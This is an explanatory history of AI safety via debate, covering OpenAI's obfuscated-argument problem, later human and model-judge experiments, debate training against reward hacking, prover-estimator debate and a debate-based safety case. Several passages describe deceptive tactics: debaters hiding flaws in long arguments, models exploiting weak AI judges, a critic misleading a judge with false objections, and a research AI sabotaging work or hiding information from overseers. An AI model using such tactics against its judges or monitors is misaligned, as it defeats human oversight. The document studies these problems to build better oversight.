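That September, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He said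 that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

The appointment brought Christiano back to OpenAI in a role overseeing its safety decisions, but it did not restore the research he had led there. It also limits his government work at CAISI, where, according to the OpenAI Foundation, he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in evaluations of any company's models.

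## Debate at OpenAI and the problem of obfuscated arguments

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate on May 3, 2018. Beth Barnes, who ran OpenAI's debate experiments, told Filan she thought Irving had come up with it while trying to understand iterated amplification. The two methods are closely related, but amplification works through every part of a hard question, while a debate narrows it to one small part that a person can judge. By April 2021, OpenAI's researchers had stopped working on debate, after finding a kind of false argument that an honest debater couldn't refute.

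### How the game works

Debate is a game for two players and a judge:

1. Both debaters, usually copies of the same model, receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the debate and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

People don't have to judge every debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, the debating model can answer questions without a debate.

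Irving and colleagues gave the example of someone choosing a holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins, even though nobody has mentioned beaches or prices. A skilled debater would have raised beaches or prices if either made a stronger case, so the one line of argument the judge sees is evidence about the others.

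Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, and an opponent can refute it by finding one part that doesn't fit. OpenAI built a website where people could try this with photographs of cats and dogs. Two players saw the photograph and the judge didn't, and each player could reveal a single pixel. An honest player might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. If the liar says it's a blade of grass, the honest player can point out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Eventually the players disagree about one pixel, and the honest player reveals it.

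The honest player usually won these informal games, but human liars can give themselves away in ways an AI system might not. As *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* later pointed out, a judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and the liar would struggle to keep up.

### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues also had a mathematical reason for optimism, drawn from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. In their model, the judge is a program that must reach its verdict quickly, meaning its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

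By itself, the program can solve only problems that have a quick method. If a model proposes solutions, the program can also handle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku. With two debaters who play optimally, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

In symbols, the debater who supports a claim q can win if:

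∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The first debater can force a win if there is an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge H accepts the claim. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, the judge can use debate to decide any problem in PSPACE.

Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can replace a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge asks her for separate counts of the two halves. There are 15 primes up to 50 and 10 from 51 to 100, so she has to lie about at least one half to reach 26. She says 15 and 11. Bob, the other debater, disputes the count for the upper half, and Alice has to divide her 11 primes between 51–75 and 76–100. They continue until they disagree about a single number. Alice says that 91 is prime, and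 the judge finds that it equals 7 × 13.

This takes at most seven rounds. It would take about 30 for all the numbers up to a billion, and the judge would still have to test only one number.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues described the result as an analogy. The assumption matters because Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and he can only guess if he can't count the primes himself.

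### Debates about handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues' first experiment used images instead of language, taken from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, which served as the judge, to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. The two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen four or six.

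| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy when the liar names no digit in advance | Accuracy when the liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

If the liar didn't have to name a digit, it won whenever the judge guessed wrong, so it could steer towards whichever wrong digit suited the pixels revealed so far. Naming a digit first removed that freedom, but the liar couldn't lose through a poor choice of digit, because the researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked.

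The large improvement supports the claim that lying is harder, but only in an easy setting, where a debater could choose a misleading pixel but couldn't lie about its colour. The debaters were search programs that hadn't learned to debate. They ran 10,000 simulations before each move and could test their moves on the judge itself. The experiment therefore measured what near-perfect play can achieve, but didn't test whether training would produce such play.

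In most of the successful lies, the debater passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let debaters reveal only the bright parts of an image, so an honest debater couldn't show the judge a dark gap where an 8 would have had a line.

### Replacing the debaters with people

An experiment with a neural network as judge can't show whether people judge well. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Amanda Askell suggested that debate might work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Debate could improve the decisions of a judge who gives up a prejudice when someone points it out, but worsen those of a judge who welcomes anything that confirms the prejudice, because the debaters would learn to supply it.

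Nobody knew which side of the threshold most people were on, and the language models of 2019 couldn't argue well enough to help find out. Irving and Askell therefore proposed using people as the debaters too. Each question would need a right answer that the experimenters knew and the judge didn't, and a wrong answer that sounded plausible. The full argument would also have to be too long to fit into the debate, or one side could write out a proof. When OpenAI announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, it said it was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists.

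In one of the earlier informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge picked the dishonest debater after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't realise the judge had misunderstood, so never corrected the mistake. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions during the debate.

### The physics debates

By late 2019, Barnes was working on human debates with Irving, Paul Christiano and Long Ouyang. Their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two people who understood the problem argued for different answers in front of a judge who knew much less physics. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90 per cent of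 the time, after spending at most 10 minutes on the debate.

At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, and the team planned to measure whether this improved the verdicts of online workers. But the debates were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Barnes and colleagues decided that statistics could wait. They looked for tactics that let a dishonest debater win or force a draw, changed the rules to stop each one, and tried again. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed the tactics and the changes, including these:

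| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoid questions and steer the debate away from weak points | Each debater makes separate claims, and the next round concerns one disputed claim |
| Make true claims that together give a false impression | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Use a phrase in two different senses | Debaters can cross-examine each other |
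| Keep returning to a pointless dispute | A debater pays part of their score to choose the next topic |
| Claim to be 99.99 per cent sure when 98 per cent is right | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

Charging debaters to choose the topic works because only a debater who can expose a lie expects to recover the payment. An honest debater who knows where the lie is can pay several times to reach it and still win back more than they spent. A dishonest debater can also pay, but will find no lie to expose in an honest argument.

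Barnes was most pleased with cross-examination, which Chelsea Voss, also of the Reflection team, had helped inspire. It dealt with the kind of ambiguity that came up in a debate about an iceberg containing air. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, displaces more water and makes the tub overflow. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone displaces more water once the air escapes, but the total displacement doesn't rise, so the tub doesn't overflow. A dishonest debater could switch between the meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacked.

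Under the new rule, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when the debater made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part is now in dispute, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it keeps to one meaning, the opponent attacks the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. If it gives different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes, such as a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

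In theory, cross-examination extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that probably contains many harder problems. But the proof again assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes found a problem with that assumption when she played both sides in a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that the water would squirt farther from one pipe. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but couldn't find the mistake.

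In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano named this the problem of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a false argument with so many steps that neither debater can locate the flaw. They gave a recipe for making one in formal logic, where "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false:

1. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true. Neither debater knows whether it is.
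2. The dishonest debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it doesn't imply F, and if A is false, the claim that A is true is wrong.
3. The dishonest debater defends each of these claims with two more, using a new uncertain statement each time.

The argument now has four claims, and after seven rounds it has 128, but still only one of them is false.

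Suppose the judge has time to check only one claim. If the honest debater knew which claim was false, they could lead the judge to it in seven choices between two halves, as in the debate about primes. But they know only that F is false, so there must be a mistake somewhere. If they guess at every choice, they will reach the false claim about once in 128 attempts, so the dishonest debater will escape detection more than 99 per cent of the time.

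The judge could instead distrust any long argument when the opponent insists that it contains a mistake. But a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument with 128 true claims. Suppose the judge thinks both situations equally likely, then checks one claim and finds that it is true. This was certain to happen with the honest argument, and had a chance of 127 in 128 with the dishonest one. The probability that the argument is honest is now:

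1 / (1 + 127/128) ≈ 0.502

The check has raised the judge's confidence from 50 to 50.2 per cent. If the judge checks 64 different claims and they all turn out to be true, it rises only to 67 per cent:

1 / (1 + 64/128) ≈ 0.67

Cross-examination doesn't solve this, because it works by catching debaters who change their story. The dishonest debater can state all 128 claims clearly at the start and explain them the same way every time. Since neither debater knows which claim is false, no question can make the dishonest one reveal it.

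This problem affects long arguments that a single mistake can ruin, but random checks work well on arguments that fail only if many of their steps are false. If a fifth of the steps have to be false before the conclusion fails, checking 10 at random will find a false one about 89 per cent of the time.

Some obfuscated arguments are also easy to recognise. Barnes and Christiano gave the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X either. The opponent can prove that the number isn't prime, but can't say which of the two claims is false. A judge who knows that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes wouldn't hold this against the opponent. A layperson judging a debate in an unfamiliar area of physics wouldn't know that the flaw was hard to find.

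Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and that honest arguments didn't look very different. They partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each had around 30 steps when it was less than half complete. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

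The problem also undid much of debate's theoretical promise. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only answers in a class called MA. These are roughly the answers with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and for the judge to check using random choices. Such a proof could still be far too long for an unaided person to check. But if there is enough computing power to check all of it, the debaters can write it out and a model trained to imitate a human checker can look for mistakes, which makes most of the elaborate rules unnecessary.

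However, the evidence that people would fall for obfuscated arguments was thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had looked over its examples and become "sufficiently convinced", but that the work was "really not very solid". She wanted someone to test whether judges could tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Even if they could, this might not be reassuring, because people don't normally use obfuscated arguments, and a model that practised debating might become much better at making them.

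### Why the debate work ended

Barnes and Christiano continued the research for about a year after Irving left in 2019. They published their account of obfuscated arguments on December 23, 2020, about a month before Christiano left, so his departure can't explain why they gave up on fixing the rules. By April 2021, Barnes was still at OpenAI but was no longer working on debate. She said the team had moved on because it believed it had found a real limitation. Irving gave much the same explanation to 80,000 Hours in 2026, saying the team had fixed one flaw after another until it got stuck on this one. He added that nobody yet had a good solution.

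Barnes and Christiano had also become interested in knowledge that debate handles badly. An experienced physicist, for example, may know that one approach to a problem usually works better than another without having a step-by-step argument for it. To prove it in a debate, the physicist would have to go back over years of examples.

Their proposed remedy was imitative generalization, in which training produces instructions for people as well as answers. Suppose every photograph of a husky in a model's training data also contains snow. An ordinary model might learn to recognise huskies by the snow. Imitative generalization would instead search for written instructions that people find believable and that help them label the photographs correctly. People would reject "if there is snow, it's a husky" and accept a description of a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

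The difficulty is that nobody can write down everything a large neural network has learned in a form people can follow. Barnes thought this came close to the hardest problems in Chris Olah's interpretability research, and said the team had no version that seemed likely to work. She and Christiano thought theory or machine learning experiments would lead to more progress on these questions than further debates between people. Christiano pursued the theory at the Alignment Research Center, where Barnes later worked too.

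The technical obstacle therefore best explains why the experiments stopped, but the loss of leaders probably explains why OpenAI didn't return to them. Barnes said that she and Christiano mostly didn't expect anyone to train AI systems with debate. They used debate to study amplification because debate was easier to test with people. A debate needs two debaters and a judge, while an amplification experiment that splits a question into 30 parts needs 30 people who can't see each other's work. A dishonest strategy that won in debate would also point to a weakness in amplification. Once they had found a dishonest strategy they couldn't prevent, debate had largely served their purpose.

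Irving was more inclined to think that developers would use debate itself, but he was at DeepMind by then and contributed only feedback and conversations to the 2020 work. OpenAI still had people with relevant experience, including William Saunders, who had built the website for the later debates, and Ouyang. But it seems to have lacked a leader who, like researchers elsewhere, wanted to continue with debate despite the obstacle.

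OpenAI later trained models to criticise answers and to write solutions that a weaker model could check, both of which use part of the idea of debate. It does not appear to have published any experiment since 2019 in which two opponents argue before a judge.

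## Debate research at DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK government and Resolution

Irving took his debate research to DeepMind in 2019, but by 2022 he hadn't built a full system. That year he told AXRP, Filan's podcast, that debates with many rounds were some way off and that his team was building the parts first. In the 2018 design the judge stayed silent until the end, but Irving now thought judges should be able to ask questions and say which side they favoured during the debate, so that debaters could correct misunderstandings.

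### Preparing language models for debate

Debaters have to find faults in each other's answers. Perez, Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They had Gopher, a DeepMind language model, write up to a million questions meant to provoke harmful answers from Gopher itself. A classifier flagged answers that looked offensive or revealed private information, which people could then check. The method found many failures at the first attempt. Irving called it a primitive form of the self-play that debate needs, because only the attacker could learn.

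A debate also has to end in something the judge can check, and few disputes can be settled by facts everybody knows. GopherCite, another DeepMind project, therefore searched the web to answer questions and supported each answer with an exact quotation from a page. When it had to answer every question, human raters found its answers plausible and supported 80 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. The figure was 67 per cent on part of ELI5, a set whose questions need longer explanations. An answer could pass this test and still be false, because a single quotation can mislead. Irving planned to let an opponent reply with other quotations.

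Irving worried about tasks outside the training data partly because of Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with human feedback. He told 80,000 Hours that Sparrow had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions, but that it readily wrote racist poems after the team trained it to write poetry.

### People as judges

Anthropic's debate research began with Sam Bowman, who led a programme with colleagues at the company and at New York University (NYU). In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) started with a simpler setup than debate. They gave people difficult questions and an unreliable chatbot to consult, with no opponent to point out the chatbot's mistakes. The people did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it. Askell, Olah and both Amodeis were co-authors.

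Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described the next step, in which two models argue for different answers and each earns a reward based on how confident the judge becomes in its answer. The judge can join in at any time and should stay undecided until one side has given fully satisfactory reasons. Bowman accepted leaving many debates unresolved as long as the judge was right about the others.

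The main test used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. This difference in access represented the advantage a more knowledgeable AI system would have over a person. In earlier experiments on the same questions, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of argument between people didn't significantly help the judge.

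*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested longer debates, with members of NYU's debating team as debaters and judges over several months. It compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who may have been told to defend the wrong answer. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. Bowman found the result reassuring but also worrying, because after months of practice the judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6 or 7 per cent of the questions.

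When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over a single adviser. GPT-4 was much worse than people at defending a wrong answer, so a lone GPT-4 adviser was less likely to fool the judge. Debate helps more when a lone adviser could seriously mislead the judge, so it was important to test more persuasive models.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes, Bowman and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, although persuasive skill could have helped dishonest debaters as much as honest ones. Irving and Bowman were enthusiastic about letting the judge ask questions, but it made no difference.

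In all these experiments, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. This setup almost guarantees that debate will help, since a judge who hasn't read the story needs someone to quote it. Bowman also pointed out that a long enough debate would quote the whole story, after which the judge could ignore the debaters.

Later experiments used questions without a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy slightly lowered it. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited people who knew little about ten scientific and technological subjects. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the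 subject, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a related question, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn.

| Questions | Debaters | Judges | Compared with | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, 2023 | People | People | One adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, 2023 | GPT-4 | People | One adviser | 80% | 78% |
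| Stories, 2024 | Language models | People | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Stories, 2024 | Language models | Weaker models | No help | 48% | 76% |
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | Language models | People | One adviser | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Little-known science, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | People | Before the debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The last result is weaker than the size of the improvement suggests. The judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have given 50 per cent, and many started below that because of their false beliefs. Debate corrected some of those beliefs, but judges still got two questions in five wrong. Accuracy on related questions that the debaters hadn't discussed rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, and Carro and colleagues say this shows that the benefit carried over, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

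Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when several people judged and their votes were weighted. Debaters could learn to exploit a mistake that one judge makes regularly, but a group is less likely to share that mistake.

### Weaker models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so DeepMind's next study used language models instead. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about five million model calls on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

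Debate beat consultancy on every task. But the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, which, as Kenton and colleagues concede, makes consultancy easy to beat. It is more useful to know whether a judge does better with a debate than by answering alone:

| Judge | Tasks with a text hidden from the judge | Tasks with no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
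| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The tasks in the last column included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges on these tasks, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped those two judges only slightly or not at all. Even on the tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it could read the text.

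The researchers usually told each model which answer to defend, but the results were more encouraging when a model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro's own choice was wrong on 12 to 29 per cent of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges noticed these mistakes much more often when an opponent argued against Gemini than when Gemini advised them alone, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. A company that trains a model on a judge's verdicts would probably accept some wrongly rejected answers, because approving wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them.

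The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues used newer models, but the results were still mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although that drop could have been due to chance. Using panels of models as judges didn't help. When a panel of judges running the same model discussed the question, those in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than those in an incorrect minority, even when they had started out more confident.

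Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition is reasonable when a human judges a superhuman system, but it is harder to meet when a company uses last year's model to judge this year's, because the two models may be about equally good at spotting errors.

### Training models to debate

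Most of these experiments used finished models that were instructed to debate but not trained to do so. Irving had proposed debate as a training method, and a model trained by debating before a judge may behave quite differently.

By the end of 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic had early results from training versions of Claude 2 to write one long argument each for a judge, which was also a version of Claude 2. Training raised the debaters' Elo rating by about 100 points, which means they would beat untrained ones about 64 per cent of the time. The judge also became more accurate, though Bowman said its scores were still not great.

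The strongest evidence so far comes from DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied training in which an AI judge supplies the rewards, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The model can learn to exploit such a judge, just as it can exploit a reward model. Irving has compared this to a Go player who practises only against a weak opponent and learns moves that would fail against a strong one.

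The researchers used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. The training didn't use those answers, but they let the researchers see when the judge was wrong. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model played both sides of the following game:

1. Alice solves a problem and writes out a solution.
2. Bob writes a short criticism of it.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct.
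4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her answers got worse. With Bob, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it. Training against the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed a little under half of the gap:

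(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The stability matters more than the gain of two percentage points, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop the training there.

In early trials without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and he won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but also prevented him from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues found that the trained critic misled the judge with false objections, although the model's own answers improved.

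Mathematics is also a favourable subject for this experiment because a critic can usually point to an error in a short solution. The arguments that OpenAI's researchers could not overcome had errors that neither debater could find.

### Debates with every step written out

Irving also worked on the theory of that problem. OpenAI's proofs about debate had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that an honest debater could win with not much more computing power than the task itself requires, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited power. The method is called doubly-efficient because the judge also has little to do.

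In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of the work, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step, even if the argument has a million. A dishonest debater can't hide a flaw in a vague claim, because the rules require the details behind every claim.

People may disagree about whether a step is right, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have the first debater predict how people would judge each step. Suppose the first debater is a model reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves out one study because of a flaw in the method. It predicts that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If the opponent objects, the judge asks human raters. The first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

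For this to work, small errors in those predictions mustn't add up to a different conclusion. The proof uses a number K to limit how much they can matter:

change in the probability of the final answer ≤ K × largest change in the probability of any one judgement

The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. It isn't necessarily small, though. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for about 20 million judgements of the disputed step:

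192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

Proofs often use generous constants for convenience, so a practical version might need far fewer.

The main drawback is that somebody has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check if they had enough time. A model that writes code, for example, would have to document every part of it so fully that the documentation answered any reasonable criticism. The original game let debaters skip most of that work. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since studied protocols of this kind that use one model and no opponent.

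### Prover-estimator debate

Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. There he and colleagues at DeepMind returned to debates that leave most of the argument unwritten. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what the second debater has to do. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true:

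1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into a few smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for those claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Alice chooses one claim to examine next, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the last three steps until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

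Alice earns points by catching Bob in an error. In the last round her reward is:

reward = s × (v − p)

Here p is Bob's probability that the claim is true, and v is 1 if the person judges it true and 0 if not. The sign s is +1 if Alice said Bob's probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she said it was about right. In earlier rounds, the same formula compares Bob's latest estimates with his previous one. Alice also gets a smaller reward at the start if her answer agrees with one drawn at random using Bob's first probability.

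Faced with the earlier obfuscated argument, in which one of 128 claims is false, Bob can say that the conclusion is certainly false but that each separate claim has a 127 in 128 chance of being true. Those estimates are consistent, because he knows that a mistake exists and doesn't know where. Suppose Alice leads the debate to one of the claims and says that Bob's probability is too low. The claim is probably true, which earns her 1/128, but if it is the false one she loses 127/128. On average she gains nothing:

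(127/128) × (1/128) − (1/128) × (127/128) = 0

Alice does no better by saying that her opponent's probability is too high. She can't gain from an argument that confuses them both, so training gives her no reason to produce one.

But Bob can treat an honest argument the same way. If Alice's conclusion depends on 128 claims, all of them true, he can again give each one a 127 in 128 chance and say that the conclusion is false. He is wrong about the conclusion, but his estimate for each claim is off by less than 1 per cent, so Alice has little error to point to in any of them. The two arguments look the same under the protocol, so it rejects both.

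Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that Alice can win only if her argument is stable. Suppose each claim has at most a probability ε of turning out differently. The argument is stable to degree ρ if:

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

If all 128 claims are necessary and one fails at random, ε is 1/128 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 128. Alice might instead claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds of them did. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is only 4. Arguments that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence are often stable in this sense, but mathematical proofs usually aren't, because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a computer proof checker for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest.

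Instability makes the method less useful but shouldn't make it approve false answers. Bob can still defeat a dishonest Alice on average when her argument is unstable. He needs more computing power than she does, and the amount grows very quickly with q, the number of claims in each split. The bound on his computing power includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can introduce only a few claims at a time.

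A larger limitation is that the proof doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a good enough Bob. It shows that a suitable Bob exists by describing a procedure that would construct him, but nobody could run that procedure because it needs the true answers, which could take exponential computing power to find. Ordinary training might still produce a good enough Bob by other means.

The first version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors on the revised version from July 2026. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* still described the protocol as a solution only for problems that people can split in a sufficiently stable way.

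### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, of the kind that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI worked out what a company would have to show if it relied on debate. Their example was an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, perhaps by reporting false results. The argument depends on four claims:

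- Training has made the system good at the debate game.
- A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The system won't become much less honest while it is in use.
- The company uses it in a setting that can tolerate some errors.

DeepMind's 2026 experiment is relevant mainly to the first claim, and the work on prover-estimator debate to the second. The fourth claim is included because debate can at best make a system honest on average. That is not enough if one wrong answer could cause a disaster, so the company also has to limit the harm a single mistake can do.

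The sketch was meant to show what research was missing, and much of it is still missing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention two gaps in particular. People may repeatedly make the same mistakes, which debaters could learn to exploit. A debater could also pass hidden information through its choice of claims. Both problems remain even if the debaters follow the rules perfectly.

### Irving's move to Resolution

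Irving left AISI in 2026 to return to the United States for family reasons. By mid-June, he and other researchers from AISI's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn, to found a non-profit called Sequent, later renamed Resolution. In its launch statement, Resolution argued that AI companies rely too much on experiments with current models, which may not show how a superintelligent one would behave. It planned to combine theory with smaller experiments and have AI systems do much of the work.

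Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed Resolution in *Import AI 461*, writing that the new organisation would be independent enough to raise the alarm if it thought the leading companies were doing something dangerous. Resolution had given the same reason for not joining one of those companies.

The founders initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave them $160 million in a process that took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution says $108 million of this is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs.

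Debate is only a small part of Resolution's plan. Resolution lists it with amplification under scalable oversight, one of several research areas. The others include learning theory, the study of models' personas, and heuristic arguments, which Christiano worked on at the Alignment Research Center. Irving told 80,000 Hours that his best guess was some combination of personas, learning theory and scalable oversight. Debate has a smaller role in this plan than it had in 2018, but Resolution is still one of the few organisations with both the money to pursue it and a leader who wants to.

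The founders also think debate can't succeed without some of the other research. A proof may show that honesty is the best strategy once both debaters play well, but it's useless if training never gets them to play that well. Prover-estimator debate has this gap, because nobody knows how to train the Bob its proof describes.

"None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale," Irving said in the interview. He thinks obfuscated arguments could defeat amplification and Constitutional AI as well as debate once models become too capable for people to supervise. He said researchers can't yet test this properly because models are poor at sustained argument. Models become less accurate after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points.

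Published experiments partly support this. In DeepMind's 2024 study, judges did no better after three rounds than after one. The 2026 training experiment gives some contrary evidence. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, the model learned to exploit it faster, but letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism offset this. So a third turn can help, at least when the models have trained for it. A three-turn debate is still very short, and the Claude debaters in the study by Carro and colleagues had only three turns each.

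## How OpenAI rebuilt its research on overseeing stronger models

Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021, as Christiano was leaving and the debate experiments were ending. He had spent the previous four years on human feedback and recursive reward modelling, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Recursive reward modelling became the team's main approach at OpenAI. Leike did not restart amplification or debate as separate projects, though several of the team's experiments overlap with those methods.

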